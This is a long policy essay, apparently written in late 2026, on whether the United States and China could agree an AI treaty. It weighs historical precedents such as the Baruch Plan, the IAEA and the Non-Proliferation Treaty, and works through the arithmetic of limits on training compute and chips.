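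Governments would sign a treaty, but private companies hold the technology, especially in the United States. Chatham House points out that regulators often lack the computers, experts and legal powers to examine a model without its developer's help. Britain's government gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the leading laboratories spend in a week.

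This obstacle seems smaller than the others. Chemical companies own the plants that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers, and their main American trade association supported ratification. Some AI companies are also asking for rules. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council in September, although Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, called the fears overblown. The American government has also shown that it can control the companies. By MacCarthy's account, it has used export controls as a licensing system for AI models, deciding which ones the public may have. It lacks the staff to judge many models quickly, but money could fix much of that.

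### What each side means by "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for state security as well as protection from accidents. China's 2023 rules require public AI services that generate text or images to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese regulator could therefore consider a model that discusses the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square unsafe in much the same sense as one that helps someone make a weapon. The government already reviews these services before release, and MacCarthy notes that it could easily adapt this system to test for other dangers.

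American usage of "safety" has narrowed. The Trump administration removed the word from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute in 2025, and Werbach describes a shift away from bias and privacy toward cybersecurity and alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

A treaty could avoid much of this by naming particular dangers instead of using the general word "safety". MacCarthy suggests naming cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, which both governments already say they fear. The United States could still end up endorsing censorship along with the safety tests if it accepted Chinese testers' certificates for "safe" models, unless those certificates covered only the dangers named in the treaty.

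### The American objection to global rules

The Trump administration objects to international bodies with authority over AI, but not to international talks about it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later, when France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from advanced AI, he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

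Trump made the economic case in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before that second meeting. He called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as Roytburg reported. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi.

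His words in Shenzhen on 19 November are less certain. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), relying on White House press pool reports, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gave the phrase as "globalist regulation", and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also took him to mean global rules. "Globalist" is more likely, since he had used the word at the UN and it could sound like "robust" in a noisy hall.

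Opposition to all robust regulation would rule out almost any useful agreement, but opposition only to globalist regulation would still allow a deal between two governments. Trump's conduct fits the second better. Three days after he attacked global oversight at the UN, his White House announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel with China. He also said in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that required careful management.

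The United States has a serious argument against a global body. Such a body would give a voice to many governments that have no frontier developers and would lose little if those developers slowed down. It would also give China a say over American companies. The argument is much weaker against a bilateral agreement, which Washington could negotiate for itself and leave if China broke it.

### China's position, and the doubts about it

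China says it wants global rules made mainly at the United Nations, a position one of its envoys repeated in April 2026 in Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). At the Security Council meeting in September, the United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Chinese officials usually connect rules on AI with access to technology. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said in December 2024 that his country opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and rules that a few countries write and impose on others (China Daily, 2024). In June 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and criticized chip controls and limits on cloud computing (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain',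 China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The global governance China wants would presumably loosen American export controls as well as make AI safer.

There is good reason to doubt how much China would accept in practice. Just before the General Assembly, more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Germany and Canada were among the sponsors and that the proposal included a global oversight body. According to Roytburg, neither the United States nor China supported the call. One might expect a government eager for binding rules to join, or at least to explain what it wanted changed.

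Beijing also risks little by supporting UN rules while Washington blocks them. Its support pleases developing countries that want access to AI, many of which are friendly to China in the General Assembly. If the United States agreed to inspections, China would have to decide whether to open its own laboratories, and Chatham House thinks it cannot open them.

The Chinese position has some substance, however. Werbach notes that China has been quicker than the United States to pass laws on AI, so its companies are already used to registering systems and submitting them for review. Beijing may well accept rules that resemble its domestic ones and let its own officials do the checking. Only an American offer with specific terms would really test this.

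### The case that a treaty would do harm

Some objections would hold even if both governments wanted a treaty. One is that a body that decides who may train a frontier model would have enormous influence over every member's economy and armed forces, and the strongest governments might capture it. The US and Chinese governments also both use facial recognition for law enforcement, and Werbach suggests that they could find common ground in resisting limits on that use. A treaty between them might then restrain companies and smaller countries while leaving state surveillance alone.

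Having no treaty can also concentrate power, in whichever company or government gets furthest ahead. The danger from a treaty depends largely on what its institution is allowed to do. One that tested models for a short list of hazards would be far less powerful than one that licensed every large training run in the world.

A treaty could also hold back useful technology. As chips get cheaper, a fixed ceiling on training compute would gradually restrict ordinary commercial and scientific work. Changing the ceiling would need the consent of governments that might benefit from keeping it. The harm would be hard to see, because patients would never know about a medicine that a forbidden model might have helped to find. Negotiators can reduce this risk by making the limits expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ran for ten years with one possible extension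 of five. But if each side knows when it may start racing again, it may be tempted to prepare early.

The hardest objection to answer is that a treaty might restrain only the side that obeys it. The usual example is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program. That deception did the United States less harm than it might have, because Nixon had already given up the American program in 1969, three years before the treaty banning such weapons. His advisers saw little military use for them. Secret cheating on AI could do much more harm if a lead of several months proved decisive. Democracies are also at a disadvantage, because journalists and employees in the United States are more likely to expose a violation than their counterparts in China.

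This argument is strong against broad promises that nobody can check. It is weaker against narrow rules whose violation the other side could detect from outside, and against promises that each country has reason to keep whatever the other does, such as human control of nuclear launches.

### Getting an agreement approved at home

A formal treaty with China would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 votes if all 100 took part. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so the treaty would need votes from both parties. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor of a UN convention on disability rights that drew heavily on existing American law, which was five votes too few to approve it. A treaty with China that limited American AI companies would be much more controversial.

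Executive agreements avoid the two-thirds vote. Some need only a simple majority in each house of Congress, as the 1972 interim agreement on American and Soviet missiles did. Others rest on the president's authority alone. A president could probably set up an incident channel or an exchange of test results this way, but could not give regulators powers that Congress had withheld. A 1961 law also forbids the government from committing to militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons without a treaty or an act of Congress. The law could cover some limits on military AI.

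A US president can easily abandon an agreement that a predecessor made without Senate approval. Chinese negotiators will have seen Barack Obama bring the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump take it out, Biden rejoin and Trump leave again. Senate approval gives only partial protection, since George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. An act of Congress that wrote the AI rules into domestic law would probably last longer than either kind of agreement alone, because a president cannot repeal it.

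In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, submits important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. If the committee approves a treaty, the president ratifies it. The committee rarely resists a treaty that the party leadership wants, so the real decision comes earlier and in private. When the leadership is unsure, it can wait. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has still not ratified it.

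Both countries can approve an intrusive treaty when their leaders want one. The US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections of private plants, by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997. The United States and China both completed ratification the next day, four days before it entered into force.

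## Which post-war institution to copy

People who want an international agreement on AI usually want to model it on an older institution. Sam Altman of OpenAI has often cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others prefer CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and one group of campaigners has named itself after the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The choice matters because these precedents placed very different burdens on the most powerful states. Most of those that lasted required little of those states, which is a problem for AI because companies in two of them, the US and China, build the most capable systems.

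### The United Nations and the veto

Fifty governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in June 1945. Members may not threaten or attack one another, and Article 25 requires them to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can impose sanctions and authorize war, so it has stronger legal powers than any other international body.

Each of the five permanent members can block the use of those powers. Under Article 27, any non-procedural decision now needs nine of the fifteen votes, and a single "no" from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France defeats it. The founders accepted this veto because the United States and the Soviet Union would not have joined without it. They had also seen how weak the League of Nations was when great powers stayed out or left. The Council has worked when all five could accept the result, as in 1990, when it authorized force to drive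 Iraq out of Kuwait. It could not act against Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 because Russia vetoed the resolution.

The United States and China both have a veto on the UN Security Council, so the Council could punish other countries for training a forbidden model but not these two, which are the most able to train one. Governments could set up a new AI council without a veto, but a great power that lost an important vote could leave, and the others would have few ways to stop it.

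### Bretton Woods and the price of admission

In July 1944, 44 governments met in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and wrote the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Members of the Fund fixed their currencies against gold or the dollar and needed its consent to change the rate by more than a tenth. In return, they could borrow foreign currency from the Fund when they ran short. Votes depended mostly on how much money each country put in, so the United States held more than a quarter of them.

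Exchange rates under the Bretton Woods system stayed fairly stable for about 25 years, until Richard Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971 without consulting the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The system lasted mainly because nearly every country needed dollars. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the IMF's founding articles but never ratified them, and in 1949 it founded its own economic bloc.

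Access to frontier models might play the role that dollars did. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models over security concerns. Days later, AI executives met heads of government at the G7 summit in France and discussed Altman's idea for an international forum to set standards. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane hoped common standards would help other countries keep their access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. The board coordinates financial rules, but its charter creates no legal obligations.

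A government can cut off online access to a model, much as a lender can refuse the next installment of a loan. That gives the bargain some force, but mostly over countries without frontier developers. China's models are only months behind America's, so it needs American ones far less than post-war Europe needed dollars. China is also building its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in July. The Jerusalem Post reported that Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both it and the American-led Pax Silica.

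### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan would have taken atomic weapons, the most dangerous technology of the day, away from every government, including the United States. In January 1946, when only the United States had such weapons, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways of removing them from national arsenals. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draft a policy.

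The consultants thought inspections would not be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended. The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors who found a national plant of that kind would then have proof of a violation.

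Countries could still have run ordinary power stations under license, using "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be unusable in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI, points out that this belief about the fuel was a technical mistake. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could seize them all if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and cooperation between the two powers than on immediate punishment.

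Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and made important changes to it. He wanted private companies to keep much of the mining and refining, and he wanted guaranteed punishment for cheats.

Baruch presented his plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed that the Authority own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, because it had to know more than anyone who might try to cheat. Governments would agree penalties in advance for making a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. "There must be no veto to protect those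 who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for a long debate.

The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources early, because the plan began with a survey of supplies. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards, its secret progress and its unknown stocks of uranium.

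Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

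On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's work in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that test ended any chance of a central atomic authority. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

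### Why it failed, and what that means for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the plan failed for so many reasons that removing one or two would probably not have saved it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, who could have shown American bombers where to strike. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable.

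Many American officials were no keener. They saw the bomb as their answer to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, described the industrial contest as "oxcart-versus-automobile". By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

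Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which probably mattered least. If a country had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war with or without a UN vote. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann said so at the time. Voting rules in an AI treaty would matter just as little if the United States or China seriously breached it, because the other's main response would be to resume its own development.

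The order of steps would be a harder problem. If an AI treaty began with a count of advanced chips, China would have to reveal how many it had obtained despite American export controls, while outsiders can already roughly estimate American capacity from companies' published spending. If it began with a halt to training, the United States would give up its lead before it could check what China was doing. Both sides would have to give something up at each stage, and they would have to agree roughly on how much.

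Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences that make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are less obvious. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more AI stops being useful. But they also thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and had fewer directly opposed interests. Those interests have probably become more opposed since.

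The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI still wants something close to the original. In its founding call, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, it demands a new "global, federal intergovernmental organization" to manage AI's gravest risks and share its benefits. It also demands a new way of making treaties, because the usual one has been too slow on climate and nuclear weapons. Guerreschi, its president, describes a campaign to persuade Trump to lead the effort jointly with China, and notes that Trump was born on the day of Baruch's speech. The coalition has ten non-governmental organizations and about 40 advisers. After a meeting in Washington in September 2026, it moved to private consultations and reported working contacts with four of the twelve influential people it hoped to reach.

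Trump seems unlikely to support a federal world body, given his attacks on global oversight of AI. A treaty that limits what companies do without taking over their laboratories could avoid part of his objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training.

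### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute entered into force in July 1957. Baruch had wanted to take nuclear technology away from governments, whereas the IAEA was meant to help them use it and check that they did not divert that help to military ends. Membership did not limit American or Soviet arsenals.

A country under full IAEA inspection declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, put seals and cameras on it, and compare what they find with the records. If they suspect a violation, the agency's 35-member board can report the country to the Security Council. In 2006 the board reported Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions that December because no permanent member vetoed them.

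The agency's worst failure was in Iraq, which built a secret weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The inspectors discovered the program's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. But it could at least search for enriched uranium and plutonium, at least one of which every nuclear weapon needs and both of which are hard to make. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) stress that nuclear weapons are physical objects that others can count, while much of AI's development happens out of sight in laboratories. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but counting them does not reveal what they are computing.

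Kissinger and Allison nevertheless propose an agency like the IAEA, at the end of a process that starts with private talks between the American and Chinese presidents. They reject plans that would subordinate great powers to a global authority because, they argue, no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. This argument explains Baruch's failure well, but it also leaves a gap in their own proposal, since the five recognized nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and at sites they choose. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect a laboratory in Brazil but would need permission to enter one in San Francisco or Beijing.

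Altman has used the comparison for years, though the details have changed. In spring 2023 he and two other founders of OpenAI proposed an IAEA for superintelligence (Klein and Patrick, 2024). The following year he also mentioned ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses (Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). In February 2026 he was still calling for "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change (Outlook India, *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulation*, 2026).

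Altman described his plan in more detail in a Financial Times article in July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess models' abilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Its members would be government representatives and independent experts. He cited aviation safety and financial standards as precedents, along with the IAEA. SiliconANGLE noted that it was unclear how the rules would be enforced, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center.

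The offer of technology in exchange for good behavior is very close to the IAEA's original bargain. It would also give OpenAI customers, so other governments have reason to study the terms carefully. It is unclear whether China would belong. In May OpenAI backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), but a month later Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries". In September OpenAI again asked for the United States to lead global standards, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Without China, the forum could still raise standards among allies, but it would do nothing about the race that worries both Altman's critics and his supporters.

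### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA most of its inspection work. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not pass them on. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

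In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. This is partly because of alliances and the cost of a bomb, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also made it easier for countries to forgo nuclear weapons because they could see their neighbors doing the same. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb. Non-nuclear members also complain, with good reason, that the five nuclear-armed members have not kept their side of the bargain.

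Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to use their lead in a similar way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* he proposes a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations in the spring, after the model found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

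This approach suits both governments better than Baruch's, because neither would have to give up its own AI models and both fear that others will misuse such models. But it could take too long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force after governments began signing it, and Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that open models and foreign developers would match Mythos within six to 18 months. The list of five nuclear powers could stay fixed for decades because building a bomb required an enormous industrial plant. An AI treaty would have to update its restrictions as the technology spread.

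It would also have to stop the release of weights for any model above that line, and countries without strong models of their own would want reliable access in exchange.

### CERN

After the war no European country could afford the machines that American physicists were building, so 12 governments signed a convention in 1953 to create CERN, a laboratory whose cost they would share. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote on the governing council. The convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. France and West Germany, enemies eight years earlier, were both founding members. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN in 1989, and physicists there discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

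Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed CERN as a model for AI research in 2017, and CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, has campaigned for a shared center since 2018. Such a center could let universities study the safety of large models that they cannot afford to train, but it would not restrain anyone. Governments could share CERN's results freely because discoveries such as the Higgs boson cannot be used to make weapons, and its members were not competing with their own companies.

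Some proposals go further by having governments build the most advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors an international project with a monopoly, in law or in practice, on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people. The project would need safeguards to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. It should also benefit countries outside the project so that they have less reason to steal its models or race against it.

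CERN has no monopoly on physics, so this proposal is closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. It would face the same obstacle, because the companies now ahead would have to hand over their work or stop. Countries would also have to decide where to put the computers. Oppenheimer's group wanted to spread out the Authority's plants so that nobody could seize them all, but copying a model's weights to several countries would give each of them the complete model.

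### A charter for all digital technology

A few proposals cover much more than AI. Richard Hill, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, published "A New Convention for Data and Cyberspace" in October 2020. A later contribution to the ITU reproduced it as an outline of what to consider in new treaty provisions. GZERO Media's *Why we need a World Data Organization now* proposed that democracies write common data rules first and leave China outside a new "Berlin Wall of data" if it refused them.

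Others look to the post-war economic order. Burwell (2022), in *Do We Need a Digital Bretton Woods?*, starts from the trade agreements that governed an economy based mostly on goods and asks what a digital economy needs. *Digital Governance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses the Bretton Woods institutions as a precedent for American leadership. Neither comparison gives much reason to expect an agreement with China, since the original Bretton Woods system worked without the Soviet Union.

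The Global Digital Compact is the broadest text that governments have accepted. A United Nations policy brief proposed it as a set of principles, objectives and actions. UN members adopted it in September 2024, but it has no legal force.

A single binding charter would have to settle privacy, censorship, trade in data and AI at once, and governments disagree about all of them. In a similar bargain, negotiators of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea spent nine years trading fishing, shipping and mining rights against one another. They produced a very good treaty in 1982, but the United States disliked the mining rules and still has not joined. AI is changing quickly, so a separate agreement on a few dangers looks much more practical.

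### Whether cooperation follows rivalry

Allies designed the institutions of 1944 and 1945 while fighting common enemies, and the victors gave themselves the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Rivalry between Washington and Moscow came afterwards, and the Baruch Plan soon failed because of it. This history doesn't support the hope behind these comparisons, that rivals will compete for a while and then, frightened or exhausted, agree on rules.

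The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their nuclear weapons programs until August 1963, 17 years after Baruch's speech. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had ended ten months earlier. Kissinger and Allison recall an American intelligence estimate from that time that Soviet retaliation could kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

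The crisis was one of several causes. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk. Each side could also detect most of the explosions the treaty banned from outside the other's territory. The negotiators left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, after failing to agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

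| Condition | 1945 | 1963 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between the leading powers | Allies who had just won a war | Rivals who had nearly gone to war | Rivals whose presidents have met three times this year |
| Experience of the danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Cuba and radioactive fallout | Accidents and break-ins, but no mass deaths from an AI failure |
| Balance of technology | American monopoly | American lead, but neither side could escape retaliation | American lead of months in models and much more in chips |
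| Detecting a violation from abroad | Difficult | Feasible for most banned tests | Difficult for training and for what a model is used to do |
| Threats from others | Revived German or Japanese power | New nuclear states, including China | Criminals, terrorists and other states with strong models |

Hardly any of the conditions of 1945 hold today. More of the conditions of 1963 do, including a worried public and a shared interest in keeping dangerous technology from others. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans wanted AI regulated. But the two most helpful conditions of 1963 are missing. Both leaders had lived through a narrow escape, and each side could watch the other's dangerous activity from outside.

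Ferguson draws a different lesson from the Cold War. He argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up, whereas China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American attack. The claim about the Soviet Union fits the missile agreements of the 1970s but not the test ban, which Moscow accepted when the United States had more than six times as many warheads. The claim about China is doubtful, because Stalin was also behind and exposed in 1946, and he built a bomb as fast as he could.

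Waiting for a crisis would be dangerous in any case. The Cuban missile crisis might have ended in war, and an AI accident could convince each government that it needed stronger systems of its own rather than an agreement. Allen argued some years ago in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence* that agreement would be much easier before armed forces had built AI into their planning. Seventeen years is also a very long time in AI. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the equivalent of the test ban would come in 2039.

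The IAEA is the more encouraging precedent. The US and the Soviet Union founded it in the middle of their arms race, 11 years after Baruch's speech and five years before the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had invaded Hungary less than a year earlier. The two powers could agree on the IAEA because it mainly checked other countries. Washington and Beijing could probably create a similar body to keep dangerous models away from third parties without first improving relations or suffering a disaster. To restrain their own laboratories, they would need a separate bargain like the US–Soviet missile agreements, in which each side accepted limits only because the other did.

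## What a treaty could restrict in AI

To restrain their own laboratories, the United States and China would first have to agree on what to limit. A treaty could restrict the computing power used in training, the chips themselves, the capabilities of finished models, how people use them, research that leads to stronger models, or the release of model weights. The choice would determine which dangers the treaty covers, how much harmless work it stops, and how closely each government must inspect the other's laboratories.

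Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties around several of these options. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above a fixed amount of compute. Two related drafts followed in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues wrote the other, longer agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do it safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty, which would stop training only when tests found unacceptable risks. No government has adopted any of these texts.

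### Training compute

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models according to their training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

Governments already use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The treaty proposals in the review would start regulating at thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. This ten-thousandfold range reflects how little anyone knows about how much training compute makes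 a model dangerous.

Scher and colleagues would divide training into three bands. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, developers would need permission to use between 10^22 and 10^24, and training above 10^24 would be forbidden. Companies could keep running models they had trained before the agreement, but could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to them.

The ban would start well below the current frontier. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its V3 model, released in December 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. The limit is deliberately low because one that turned out to be too high could be disastrous, and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year.

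A limit on training does not cover other ways to make a model more capable. Some models improve a great deal when they work longer on each answer. A developer could also use distillation to build a strong small model within the limit. The draft partly deals with this by allowing only approved methods in any run above 10^22 FLOP, so the authorities could decline to approve distillation.

A ceiling would also stop some useful work. The American company EvolutionaryScale used just over 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a model that helps biologists design proteins, so the ceiling would have made it illegal. The draft lets officials exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. They would then have to judge whether a model presented as medical was really a general one, and companies would have a strong incentive to apply for exemptions.

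An equal ceiling would not affect the two countries equally either. American companies could keep running their existing models, while Chinese companies could no longer train anything to match them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it would do little to make the ceiling look fair.

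### The arithmetic of a compute limit

The time a training run takes is the number of operations (FLOP) divided by the combined speed of the chips. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40 percent of its top speed. Sixteen H100s, performing 6.4 × 10^15 a second together, would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

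| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years for the same 16 chips. They assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and gets half the chip's top speed instead of about 40 percent. These assumptions are optimistic about the developer's speed, which makes them safer for setting a limit.

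The draft lets people keep 16 chips without registering them. The owner of such a cluster could pass the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the threshold for the ban. Ten of these clusters working together over the internet could reach it in six months, so the draft also restricts research on training a model across machines in different places. A company with 100,000 chips would reach it in less than a working day, so enforcing the limit on large developers depends entirely on knowing what their chips are doing.

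Suppose training methods then become ten times more efficient. A model that once took 10^24 FLOP now takes 10^23, and the 16 unregistered chips can train it in six months instead of five years. The treaty's ceiling hasn't changed, but a model trained under it can now be much stronger. To restore the original protection, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to 10^23 FLOP and the number of unregistered chips allowed from 16 to one.

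Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or to a tenth in a little over two years. If that rate has held since December 2024, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 using about a third of the compute allowed under the draft's ceiling. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own.

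### Chips and data centers

A treaty could limit who may own AI chips and how many they may own, instead of how much training they do. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Both 2025 drafts would put every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into registered facilities within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and run permitted software on them, but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

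Members could normally buy chips from one another, while exporters would normally have to refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. This would give governments a reason to join, but it would also leave countries that stayed out with little advanced computing of their own, even if they had never planned to train a frontier model.

Most AI chips do ordinary work such as answering customers' questions or recommending films, so a strict limit on their number would be very expensive. A stricter plan would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country breaking such a treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. They still prefer to keep the chips and monitor their use, because without the chips the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

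Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have clusters above the limit, but these are harder to inspect because neither wants foreigners inside. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. That would make the agreement easier to sign but also easier to cheat on, because a military data center is an obvious place for a secret training run.

### Dangerous capabilities and the conditional treaty

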